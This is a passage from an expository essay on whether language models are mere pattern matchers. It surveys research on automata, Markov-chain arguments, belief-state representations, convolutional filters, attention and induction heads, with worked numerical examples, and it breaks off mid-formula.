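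Numerical precision also affects what these models can compute. Language models assign probabilities to strings, whereas the usual theory concerns machines that accept or reject them. *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Nowak, Svete and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares language models with probabilistic machines. A transformer with logarithmic precision and chain of thought can simulate any probabilistic Turing machine. Recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits and chain of thought are exactly as powerful as finite automata that move between states at random.

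Like the proof that ELIZA's framework is Turing complete, these results rely on feeding output back in as input, with as much room as the computation needs. They show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that a model will write the right steps when given a problem.

### What trained transformers learn

The flip-flop task shows that transformers can fail to learn a solution they are able to represent. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), Liu, Ash and colleagues trained networks on strings that pair the instructions "write", "ignore" and "read" with single bits. After "read", the network must produce the bit that followed the latest "write". In "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 1. An automaton needs to store only one bit to do this, and a two-layer transformer can represent a perfect solution.

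A one-layer LSTM, an older recurrent design, got every test string right in all 100 runs. The transformers had 20 times as much training data and seemed perfect on strings like those in training. But when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of "ignore" instructions, the transformers made occasional errors that were hard to predict. The researchers call these errors attention glitches. Training that pushed attention to focus on fewer positions cut the errors about tenfold but did not eliminate them.

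The transformers had learned to look back for the right instruction, but they did so unreliably. Their errors do not show that they relied on local patterns. A model that used only the last few tokens would have had to guess whenever the latest "write" was far back, and the transformers were mostly right even then.

Transformers did worse on parity when the training signal was weaker. Butoi and colleagues trained small networks to accept or reject whole strings, using 10,000 examples of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500. The best of 40 transformers scored 60 percent on parity, where guessing scores about 50 percent, while the best recurrent networks scored 100 percent. Liu and colleagues had given their networks the correct state at every position, which makes parity easier to learn. Parity is particularly hard to learn by gradient descent from final answers alone.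 The best transformer was almost perfect on Majority.

Another of their languages, Even Pairs, contains the strings in which "01" and "10" together occur an even number of times. Each occurrence marks a change of symbol, so the total is even exactly when the first and last symbols are the same. The language can therefore be recognized by comparing those two symbols, without computing the parity of the count. Transformers averaged 99 percent on it. The difficulty of a language for a transformer depends on whether there is an easy way to recognize it, even if its definition suggests a long count.

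Larger models show a similar split. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* introduces StateBench, a test with problems at each of the four levels. Transformers with 275 million parameters, trained directly on sequences of up to 256 updates, learned to set and overwrite variables but did not fully learn to swap them, even at the lengths they had trained on. The researchers also tested four leading commercial models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when variables were only set or overwritten. On problems that swapped variables or changed a variable based on its old value, their accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

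*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* offers an explanation for the difference. A transformer can re-read its whole input, so it can often find the right passage instead of keeping track of a state. For example, it only has to find the latest assignment to learn the current value of an overwritten variable. But after a long series of swaps, no single passage contains the answer.

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama tested whether trained language models could learn an unfamiliar automaton from examples in the prompt. They generated random automata with three states and three symbols. In one task, the prompt gave 30 symbols and the automaton's output after each of the first 29, and the model had to supply the last output. They compared the models with n-gram programs, which find earlier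 occurrences of the last few symbols and copy what came next.

A simple 6-gram program scored 93.5 percent, while the best language model scored 88.7 percent and GPT-5, the newest model in the study, scored 83.6 percent. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but no general theory of language. Yet when the prompt explained that a three-state automaton had produced the verdicts, GPT-5 scored 96.7 percent, the same as a program that tries every possible three-state automaton. GPT-5 could evidently solve the problem once the prompt specified what kind of problem it was. On a second task, completing strings, GPT-5 still scored lower than the n-gram programs after such an explanation.

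These results don't fit well with the idea that language models are pattern matchers in the simplest sense. On the first task, a program that only matched local patterns beat every model until the prompt described the rule. GPT-5 then used the rule to beat that program.

### Klein's case that transformers emulate automata

The philosopher Colin Klein accepts that transformers do something like what automata do, and makes this central to his account of language models. In *What do Language Models Model?* (2025), he argues that language models model the body of text they learned from, not the human abilities that produced it. He restricts the argument to simple transformers, takes his examples from the first GPT and calls his positive account speculative.

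Klein starts from the fact that in most language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, so adding words to the end of a text leaves what the model computed at earlier positions essentially unchanged. He calls this substring invariance. He thinks human grammar, by contrast, needs richer structures, such as trees, in which later words can change the role of earlier ones. For example, "fish" is a verb in "To fish, you need a rod" but a noun in "To fish, you are a giant", and only the later words show which it is.

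An automaton's sequence of states has the same invariance, since new symbols never change the states it has already visited. Klein takes this, together with the shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found, to suggest that a transformer computes the states of some automaton that could have produced its training text. He thinks language contains many learnable ways of continuing and transforming text, and that people also do a good deal of their writing by following them, so he doesn't mean this description as a put-down.

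Substring invariance is weak evidence that transformers work like finite automata, because every program that reads from left to right has it. For example, a parser that builds a tree as it reads, using memory that grows with the sentence, leaves its earlier states unchanged. A program that updates its answer to Majority after each symbol does too, although no finite automaton can compute Majority.

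The "fish" example has a similar problem. The model cannot revise what it computed at "fish", but at "need" or "are" it can attend back to "fish" and represent it there as a verb or a noun. Klein anticipates this reply and answers that later positions would then have to carry the structure of everything before them, for which he sees no obvious mechanism. But a position doesn't have to carry all of that structure, because it can use information from earlier positions through attention.

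Klein's conclusion is also true, in a sense, of any model with a finite context window, because, as Klein notes, an automaton with enough states could serve as a look-up table for all possible inputs. For GPT-2's vocabulary and context window, it would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states. In the same sense, every laptop is a finite automaton. The claim is interesting only if a much smaller automaton would be enough. Klein suggests that this may be the surprising lesson of transformers, but he does not say what that automaton would be.

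His account predicts that if transformers rely on shortcuts, they should struggle with automata that have no shortcut of fixed depth. The StateBench results on swaps fit this prediction, but the same models also failed on long problems at the soluble level, where such shortcuts exist. The parity networks count, which an automaton would not do, and they count badly. Transformers can also return to any earlier token in their context, while an automaton keeps only its current state. The evidence better supports the claim that transformers emulate particular automata, over the lengths and counts that training covered, than the claim that a language model as a whole emulates one.

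## Hidden Markov models, and the argument that a language model is a Markov chain

The simple machines most like language models are n-gram models, Markov chains and hidden Markov models, which are all probabilistic. Some critics argue that a language model is literally a Markov chain, and therefore a statistical pattern matcher.

### N-grams and Markov chains

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, using counts from its training text. Given "She poured the tea into the", a trigram model (n = 3) uses only "into the". If "into the" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "cup" follows it 5 times, the model gives "cup" a probability of 0.005. A 4-gram model uses "tea into the". If that occurs 20 times, 9 of them before "cup", the probability rises to 0.45.

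Longer contexts give better predictions, but most of them never occur in the training text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples. The usual remedy, called backoff, is to use the longest ending of the context that does occur in the text.

A Markov chain is a random process that moves between states, where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. A trigram model is a Markov chain whose states are pairs of tokens. If "cup" comes after "into the", the chain moves from the state "into the" to the state "the cup". In a chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens.

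### Hidden Markov models and belief states

In a hidden Markov model, the states also form a Markov chain, but an observer sees only the symbols that the states emit at random. Suppose there are two states, A and B. At each step the process stays where it is with probability 0.9. State A emits x with probability 0.8 and y with probability 0.2, and B does the reverse. An observer who starts with no preference between A and B, and then sees x twice, should reason as follows:

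1. After the first x, multiply the probability of each state by its chance of emitting x. This gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for B. Dividing by the total gives a probability of 0.8 for A.
2. Allow for a possible switch before the next symbol. The probability of A becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
3. After the second x, multiply again. This gives 0.74 × 0.8 = 0.592 for A and 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.052 for B, so the probability of A is 0.592 / 0.644, or about 0.92.

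These probabilities are the observer's belief state. If the third symbol is y, the belief in A drops to about 0.56, whereas it would have been 0.2 if y had been the first symbol. The best prediction therefore depends on more than the latest symbol, and in this example no fixed number of recent symbols determines it exactly. But the observer doesn't have to remember the symbols, because the belief state contains all the information in them that helps predict future symbols.

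*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule as η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η is the list of current probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and **1** is a column of ones. The rule combines the first two steps above.

### The argument, premise by premise

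The argument that a language model is a Markov chain, and therefore a pattern matcher, runs like this:

1. A language model has a fixed context window, and earlier text has no effect on it.
2. The tokens in the window determine the probabilities for the next token.
3. The number of possible windows is finite, so the model is a Markov chain with finitely many states.
4. Such a chain can only reproduce statistical regularities, so the model is a pattern matcher and does not reason.

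Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues proved the third step in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024). The states of their chain are all the strings that fit in the window. Each new token lengthens the string until the window is full, after which each new token pushes out the oldest one. With two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three, the chain has 14 states, and from "011" it can move only to "110" or "111". The proof doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, so it applies to any design that writes one token at a time from a limited window. *Transformers as Markov processes*, a post from HLRS, the Stuttgart supercomputing centre, reaches the same result informally by following what a small GPT does with its input.

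Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes the fourth step. He describes a language model as an implicit Markov kernel, a function that gives each context a probability distribution over next tokens. For a model to reason, in his terms, its kernel must meet two logical conditions. Rewording a prompt without changing its logic should hardly change the model's predictions. And if a rule of inference leads from x to y, the model should give y a probability close to one after x.

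Højer argues that training enforces neither condition, since it only rewards matching the frequencies in the text. He also cites experiments in which irrelevant changes to a problem altered the models' answers. He concludes that any logic in the outputs comes from regularities in the data, and he prefers to call the process "inference", in the statistical sense, rather than reasoning.

### Why the last step does not follow

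With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a context window of 1,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible full-length contexts. Nobody could store a table of that size, let alone fill it by counting. Zekri and colleagues compare the roughly 5 × 10¹¹ tokens GPT-3 was trained on with the roughly 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries its transition table would have. The model has to compute each entry as needed, and its equivalence to a Markov chain does not show how it does this.

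A program could read the last 1,000 tokens, treat them as a logic problem, search for a proof for up to a minute and print the next token of its answer. Its output would depend only on a fixed window, so it would also be a finite Markov chain. On problems it can solve within a minute, it could also meet both of Højer's conditions perfectly. The first three premises are therefore compatible with reasoning by any definition. The description "finite Markov chain", like "finite automaton", fits every computer with finite memory.

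Højer concedes that the kernel is implicit, that transformers compute their probabilities quite differently from a discrete Markov model, and that chain of thought makes them more expressive. He asks whether these complications should change how we think of the computation. They should, because the dispute is about how the model computes. Without the Markov chain argument, his case rests on what training rewards and on the models' failures in tests. Both are relevant evidence, but their relevance doesn't depend on the equivalence between language models and Markov chains.

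The statistician Cosma Shalizi also regards language models as finite-order Markov models, but draws a different lesson. In his online notes, *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), he points out that anyone who tried to learn such a chain from counts would keep meeting contexts that had never occurred before, so the network must be doing some complicated kind of smoothing that carries information from one context to others. He contrasts "It's just a Markov model" with "You can do that with just a Markov model!?", because people have long built Markov models of text and, as far as he knows, none of the earlier ones came close to what language models do.

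### What the equivalence does establish

The equivalence shows that text has no influence once it leaves the window, unless something puts it back, such as notes the model has written. Shalizi gives an example where this matters in principle. In the "even process", 1s come in blocks of even length, while 0s come in blocks of any length. A two-state hidden Markov model produces it. State A emits 0 and stays, or emits 1 and moves to B, with equal probability. State B always emits 1 and returns to A. To predict the next symbol, an observer only has to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. But when a block of 1s fills the whole window, a finite-order chain can't determine which it is.

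With a window of 1,000 symbols this would almost never happen, because the chance that the 1,000 symbols after a 0 are all 1s is 1 in 2⁵⁰⁰. Shalizi's more practical worry is that a chain would need a separate rule for each length of block, which is true of a table filled from counts. A transformer could count the 1s instead, though the parity experiments suggest that it may do so unreliably.

Zekri and colleagues also proved that the chain has a unique stationary distribution. If the model generated tokens forever, the share of time it spent in each context would settle at a value that does not depend on the prompt. After n tokens, the remaining influence of the prompt is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1), where K is the window length and ε is the smallest probability of moving from one full context to another in K steps.

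In the 14-state example, the chain settled within about 300 steps at an ordinary level of randomness. For a real model, the bound has no practical use. The probabilities of reaching the 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible contexts add up to one, so the smallest cannot be more than 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. With a probability that small, the bound would start to fall noticeably only after a text vastly longer than anyone could generate.

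### How many predictions n-gram rules reproduce

A model with an enormous number of possible contexts could still behave much like a simple n-gram model in practice. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, tested this on a 160-million-parameter transformer he trained on simple children's stories. He compared the model's predictions with those of 378 rules based on counts from the training data. The rules use up to seven recent tokens, and each token is kept, dropped or replaced with a wildcard that matches any token. For "the tired dog", for instance, one rule finds every training passage with "the", any token and "dog", then counts what came next. For each prediction, Nguyen looked for the rule that came closest to the model's output.

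The best rule and the model gave the same most likely next token 79 percent of the time on new stories, and 68 percent of the time in a similar experiment on Wikipedia. In one story, both predicted "play" after "loved to", where the text had "climb". Late in training, the model's predictions kept getting closer to those of longer rules, even after they had started to move away from those of short ones.

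These figures are high, but Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the model's prediction, and having 378 rules to choose from makes a match much easier to find. Some of the rules he shows are based on only one or two passages in the training data. A single rule fixed in advance, backoff with up to seven tokens, matched the model's prediction only 57 percent of the time. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, because they don't predict which rule will fit next. He also thinks leading language models clearly do much more than these rules describe, such as writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics on request.

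### Belief states inside transformers

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models to see whether they would track belief states, which are probabilities over the hidden states. An n-gram rule predicts from strings that occurred before, whereas a program that tracks belief states has to infer these probabilities, which no string contains.

One of these models has three states and three symbols. A belief about its state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear formula to compute the three probabilities from the 64 numbers at each position in the transformer's last layer. The formula reproduced the fractal, and it also worked on the 80 percent of inputs not used in the fitting.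 When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fractal disappeared, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

A second process emits two random bits, followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same probabilities for the next symbol but different probabilities for later ones. The transformer was trained to predict the next symbol, but its internal representations distinguished these states and so also contained information about later symbols. Distances between true belief states accounted for 95 percent of the variation in distances between the representations, while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for 31 percent.

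Exact belief updating processes one symbol at a time, but attention processes all positions at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains how a one-layer transformer still approximates the exact update. Attention treats each past symbol as separate evidence about the current state and adds up the corrections, with weights that shrink exponentially with distance. In the two-state example, the latest x adds 0.3 to the starting belief of 0.5, and the x before it adds 0.24. The total is 1.04, which can't be a probability, while the exact belief is 0.92. In the trained transformers, the small neural network after attention turned this sum into something close to the exact beliefs.

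Transformers also separate hidden causes whose effects are combined in each token. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes at once and merged their outputs into single tokens, with nothing to indicate that there were five. A joint belief about all the processes varies in 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 10. During training, the transformer's representations shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a separate set of dimensions for each process.

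All these experiments used small artificial processes. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. Jerpelea had a language model write text while he nudged its internal numbers in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed at random, always to a neighbour. A transformer trained only on this text encoded estimates of which direction was active. A linear readout picked the right one 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing and 76.2 percent for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process.

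Much of that success did not depend on learning the ring. A control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump anywhere, reached 52 percent on the same documents. The two models did equally well until the first change of direction in a document, and the model that had learned the ring did better only after that. Belief tracking predicts this pattern, because information about how states follow one another is useless before a change.

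### Whether the models use these beliefs

Finding a belief state in a network's internal numbers doesn't show that the network uses it. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) tested this by changing the internal numbers of Llama-3.2, a Meta language model. They gave the model long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and after about 100 numbers its predictions matched the bell curve. When the average jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted average followed quickly, while the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. The internal representations for different averages lay along a curved line. When the researchers moved the representations along that line, the predicted average shifted and the spread stayed roughly right.

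In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models sequences from 75 hidden Markov models, with no training on the task. The language models' predictions generally approached the optimum as the sequences grew longer. The ideal belief state could be decoded from inside Qwen-3-1.7B, but in some early layers, replacing the internal numbers with those from another sequence did not steer the prediction accordingly. In OLMo-2-1B, such replacements failed entirely, although the belief state was easy to decode.

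Dai and colleagues found that, of the simpler algorithms they compared, a "soft n-gram" best explained what drove the models' predictions. It predicts from a short window of recent symbols, using weights that it adjusts as the sequence goes on. They conclude that the models approximate belief tracking with such windows, even where a longer memory would predict better.

This is fairly good evidence that small language models rely on local patterns for such tasks. But the hidden Markov models were generated at random, so the language models could not have learned the right weights from their training text and had to work them out from the prompt. A system that does this is matching patterns it has just learned, which is more than Højer's description of regularities in the training data suggests.

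Post-training can also change how a model uses its belief states. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, took small networks that tracked belief states and trained them on a task that needed only part of each belief. After training on example answers, an unneeded part was still 98 percent as easy to decode as before, but its influence on the network's decisions had fallen to 15 percent of its earlier level. By contrast, networks trained with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the original model kept using the unneeded part in their decisions.

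### Context and step-by-step reasoning

The Markov-chain argument treats dependence on a limited context as a sign of mere pattern matching. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) argue almost the opposite in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*. They place pattern recognition and step-by-step reasoning at opposite ends of a spectrum, based on the number of earlier tokens, c, that the next token depends on. When c is small, a model can work through a problem in short steps, each needing only the result of the previous one. When c is large, the model has to respond to the whole text at once, and it relies on resemblance to examples.

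Nadgir and colleagues represent reasoning as a path through a graph. Each point is a sequence of c tokens, and each edge adds one token and drops the oldest. A model trained on every edge can join the edges into paths that were not in its training data. They prove that, on average, |E|/ε random training paths are enough to cover all but a fraction ε of the possible paths, where |E| is the number of edges.

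The bound depends on the number of edges because it adds up the paths left uncovered by each missed edge. If a share p of all paths use an edge, n random examples miss that edge with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected share of paths left uncovered because of that edge is therefore at most p(1 − p)ⁿ, which is always less than 1/n. Adding this up over all the edges gives an expected uncovered share of less than |E|/n.

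For 20 tokens and c = 2, their formulas allow a graph with at most 4,200 edges and at least 601 million paths. About 84,000 examples would be enough to cover 95 percent of those paths. The examples can also be short, because paths of length 5 or less cover every edge, while the longest path has a length of at least 34. In their experiments, the number of examples that transformers needed grew in proportion to the number of edges.

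The theorem covers only new combinations of familiar steps, so it gives no reason to expect a model to take a step it has never seen. Another experiment suggests the same limit. When the researchers disguised the tokens with substitutions that depended on their position but left the underlying structure intact, the transformers needed many more examples, as if they had learned the visible steps rather than the structure.

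To test the idea on a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct further on 50,000 equations. Some versions wrote out the current equation after each operation, while others listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides".

| What the model wrote | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Operations, with the current equation after each | 0.973 |
| Operations only | 0.587 |
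| The answer alone | 0.564 |

Listing only the operations was hardly better than answering directly. In the operations-only model, 16.6 percent of correct answers followed incorrect steps, so the answers did not always come from the written reasoning. The model that wrote out each equation never reached a correct answer after incorrect steps. When the researchers inserted an equation from a different problem, this model tended to ignore everything earlier and solve the new one.

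Although the step-by-step version reasoned better, its reliance on the last line it had written made it easier to disrupt. When the researchers replaced some of the operations with random ones, which the model could have undone, it did worse than the operations-only version. With a 30 percent chance of replacement at each step, it solved 190 problems, and the operations-only version solved 428.

In a task about stories, the model had to say where a character would look for an object that someone else had moved. It scored 0.866 when it wrote out who believed what after each event, and 0.438 when it wrote a narration of roughly similar length without those summaries, so the length of the reasoning does not explain the higher score.

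Finally, Nadgir and colleagues tested two larger reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, without training them further. They gave the models only the prompt and the most recent part of their reasoning. When this part was about a tenth as long as the average chain of thought, both models kept roughly 90 percent of their usual accuracy on school mathematics problems and 80 percent on harder ones. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model kept 65 percent and the larger one 80 percent. When the smaller model was instead given the same number of tokens chosen at random from its earlier reasoning, it kept almost none of its accuracy in mathematics.

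The prompt stayed in context throughout, so these models still depended on more than the last few tokens. Højer could also reply that each local step is a learned regularity. That is true in the wide sense of "pattern matching", but it is also true of someone solving an equation line by line with rules learned at school.

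## Fixed filters in convolutional networks and attention in transformers

A convolutional network matches patterns more literally than an automaton or a Markov chain does. Each layer slides small templates, called filters, along the input and outputs how well each one fits at every position. These networks were the leading method for image recognition for most of the 2010s, and researchers have also built language models from convolutions. Convolutional and attention layers both compute a weighted sum over positions in the input, but they determine the weights differently.

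### Convolution as template matching

A convolutional network might apply the filter (−1, 0, 1) to the input 0 0 0 1 1 1. It places the filter over the first three numbers, multiplies each by the filter number at the same position, and adds the products. Then it moves the filter one step to the right and repeats the calculation.

| Numbers under the filter | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |
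| 0, 0, 1 | −0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | −0 + 0 + 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | −1 + 0 + 1 | 0 |

The output is high where the input steps up from 0 to 1, and zero where the input is flat. A step down would give −1. The filter is therefore a template for a rising edge, and the output measures how closely each part of the input resembles it. In an image, a filter covers a small square of pixels instead of a short row.

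Training sets the numbers in the filter, which then stay the same for every input. The filter's size is also fixed, so each output here depends on three neighbouring numbers, whatever their values. "Pattern matcher" is a fair name for a single layer of this kind, because it only compares stored templates with the input.

A stack of layers is harder to describe this way. If every filter has width three, a filter in the second layer covers five of the original numbers, and one in the third covers seven. Between layers, the network usually replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets the stack compute things that no single template can. Without that step, the whole stack would be equivalent to one larger filter.

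A single template cannot detect when exactly one of two features is present, a condition called XOR. Suppose a template gives the features weights a and b and responds when the total exceeds a threshold t. It must respond to either feature alone, so a and b are both greater than t. It must not respond when neither is present, so t is at least zero. But then a + b is also greater than t, and the template wrongly responds when both are present. Two layers can detect XOR. Let x and y each be 1 if the corresponding feature is present and 0 if it is absent. One unit computes x + y, and another computes x + y − 1 with negative results set to zero. The next layer subtracts twice the second result from the first, which gives 1 when exactly one feature is present and 0 otherwise.

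### What older image classifiers relied on

A network that can combine templates in this way might still rely mostly on small local patterns. Researchers tested this between about 2018 and 2020, mainly on image classifiers designed between 2012 and 2015. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories.

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built image classifiers called BagNets. These score each small patch of an image separately for every category and then average the scores, so they cannot use the arrangement of the patches. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, taken from images 224 pixels wide, the right category was among the network's top five guesses for 87.6 percent of images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels the figure was 80.5 percent, which matched AlexNet,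 a well-known network from 2012. The networks often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up for the camera.

BagNets show that small patches contain enough information, but an ordinary network could still work differently. To test this, Brendel and Bethge gave VGG-16, a standard network, images scrambled to keep local features but destroy the overall layout. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, while people found the scrambled images much harder. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of an image more than VGG-16 did, so they resemble BagNets less.

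Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, and ResNet-50, another standard network, chose it 22.1 percent of the time. They then retrained the same design on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The retrained network chose the shape 81 percent of the time. The original network preferred texture because of the images it was trained on, not because convolution requires it.

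Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that the networks preferred texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that the mixed images carried texture across the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy after they smoothed away texture, but only 28 percent after they cut the images into small squares and shuffled them, which destroys local shapes. On the shuffled images, people kept 76 percent of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62 percent.

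On either account, the older classifiers depended heavily on local patterns, and better training reduced that dependence without any change of design.

### Circuits built from filters

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines how filters combine in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Some of its units respond to curves at a particular angle. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers, through weights that form the shape of a curve. At each point along that shape, an early detector with a similar orientation raises the unit's response, and one with the opposite orientation lowers it. The weights are still a template, but the network applies it to the outputs of other templates. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers set the weights of an artificial network by hand according to the same scheme, and its units responded to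 curves much as the originals did.

InceptionV1 uses more than a larger template to detect dog heads. It has one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later layer combines them into units that respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues note that the network could have responded to eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and they are somewhat surprised that gradient descent produced the more orderly solution. They also report circuits that compute AND, OR and XOR over high-level features.

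The examples are selected, and the same network has units that are harder to interpret, including one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The circuits are also compatible with the experiments on whole networks, since a classifier can contain a well-organised dog-head detector and still base many of its decisions on fur.

### How attention computes its weights

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) write convolution and attention in the same form. The output at position i is Σⱼ w(i, j)uⱼ, where w(i, j) is the weight on uⱼ, the information from position j. In a convolution, the weight depends only on the distance i − j, whereas in attention it depends on what is at the two positions.

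To compute the weights, the model turns the numbers at each position into three new lists, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and uses the results to average their values. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of tables Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains the score for each query and key, obtained by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Longer lists tend to produce larger scores, and dividing by √d compensates for this. Softmax, which also produces the model's final probabilities, turns each row of scores into weights.

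Suppose that there are three positions, d is 4, and the query at the third position is (2, 0, 0, 0):

| Position | Key | Score | Score divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.79 | 10 |
| 2 | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The exponentials of the scores are e² ≈ 7.39 for the score of 2 and e⁰ = 1 for each of the two scores of 0. Dividing each by their sum, 7.39 + 1 + 1 = 9.39, gives weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is about 7.9, which is most of the value at the first position.

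If a different input put the matching key second, the attention weights would be 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, although no parameter had changed. The filter (−1, 0, 1), by contrast, gives the left-hand number a weight of −1 in every input.

Training fixes the parameters that produce attention's queries, keys and values, and therefore how the model compares positions. Which positions match depends on the prompt, so a transformer can use an association that first appears there. If a user writes that a "zorple" costs 14 euros and later asks for the price, the model can retrieve 14 from the earlier sentence, even if no training text contains the word "zorple".

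### Induction heads and the case for the label

Attention also provides some of the best evidence for calling transformers pattern matchers. It compares a query with keys, which is a form of matching, and outputs an average of the values weighted by similarity. When one score is much higher than the rest, the output is almost entirely the value from the best match, as in a nearest-neighbour program whose stored examples come from the prompt.

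The clearest case is the induction head. Transformers run several attention operations side by side in each layer, called heads, each with its own parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a pair of heads that continue repeated sequences. If the name "Tim Rice" appears early in a text and "Tim" appears again later, they work as follows:

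1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Rice" now carries a record that "Tim" came just before.
2. At the second "Tim", the query of the induction head matches that record, so the head draws on the position of "Rice".
3. The head copies what it finds there and raises the probability that "Rice" comes next.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more probable. They call this a simple algorithm and contrast it with memorising a table of n-gram statistics, because the rule works for any two tokens.

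Olsson and colleagues also propose that similar heads match related words as well as exact repetitions, and that such heads account for most in-context learning. By in-context learning they mean that a model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones, because it has more text to go on. In the 34 transformers they studied, induction heads formed early in training, in the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. Models with a single layer had no induction heads. When they changed the design so that the heads could form at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, they rate their evidence as medium and mostly correlational.

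*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more direct test on somewhat larger models, using artificial sequences. When the researchers disabled every induction head, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little effect.

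It seems right to call an induction head a pattern matcher. Its ability to handle new words is consistent with this, because ELIZA's templates could also copy an invented verb into a reply. But that ability is evidence against the cruder view that the model can only reproduce combinations of words from its training text.

On other tasks, matching explains less. *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (Bhattamishra, 2026) describes experiments in which GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 had to infer unfamiliar rules for labelling strings of bits from examples in the prompt. They did about as well as nearest-neighbour programs, which fits the description "pattern matching". But small transformers trained for such tasks came close to the best possible learning algorithm for several simple classes of rule, although they did close to chance on parity. When the examples were chosen to single out one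 rule, a transformer could also switch to a method that needed fewer examples, which a plain nearest-neighbour program cannot do.

### Feed-forward layers as memories

The small neural network in each transformer layer can also be described as matching. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats both this network and attention as associative memories, which retrieve stored items by their content. Attention forms short-term associations from the prompt, while the small network holds long-term ones from training.

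The arithmetic makes the comparison easy to see. In its basic form, the small network computes

Σᵢ max(0, kᵢ · x)vᵢ

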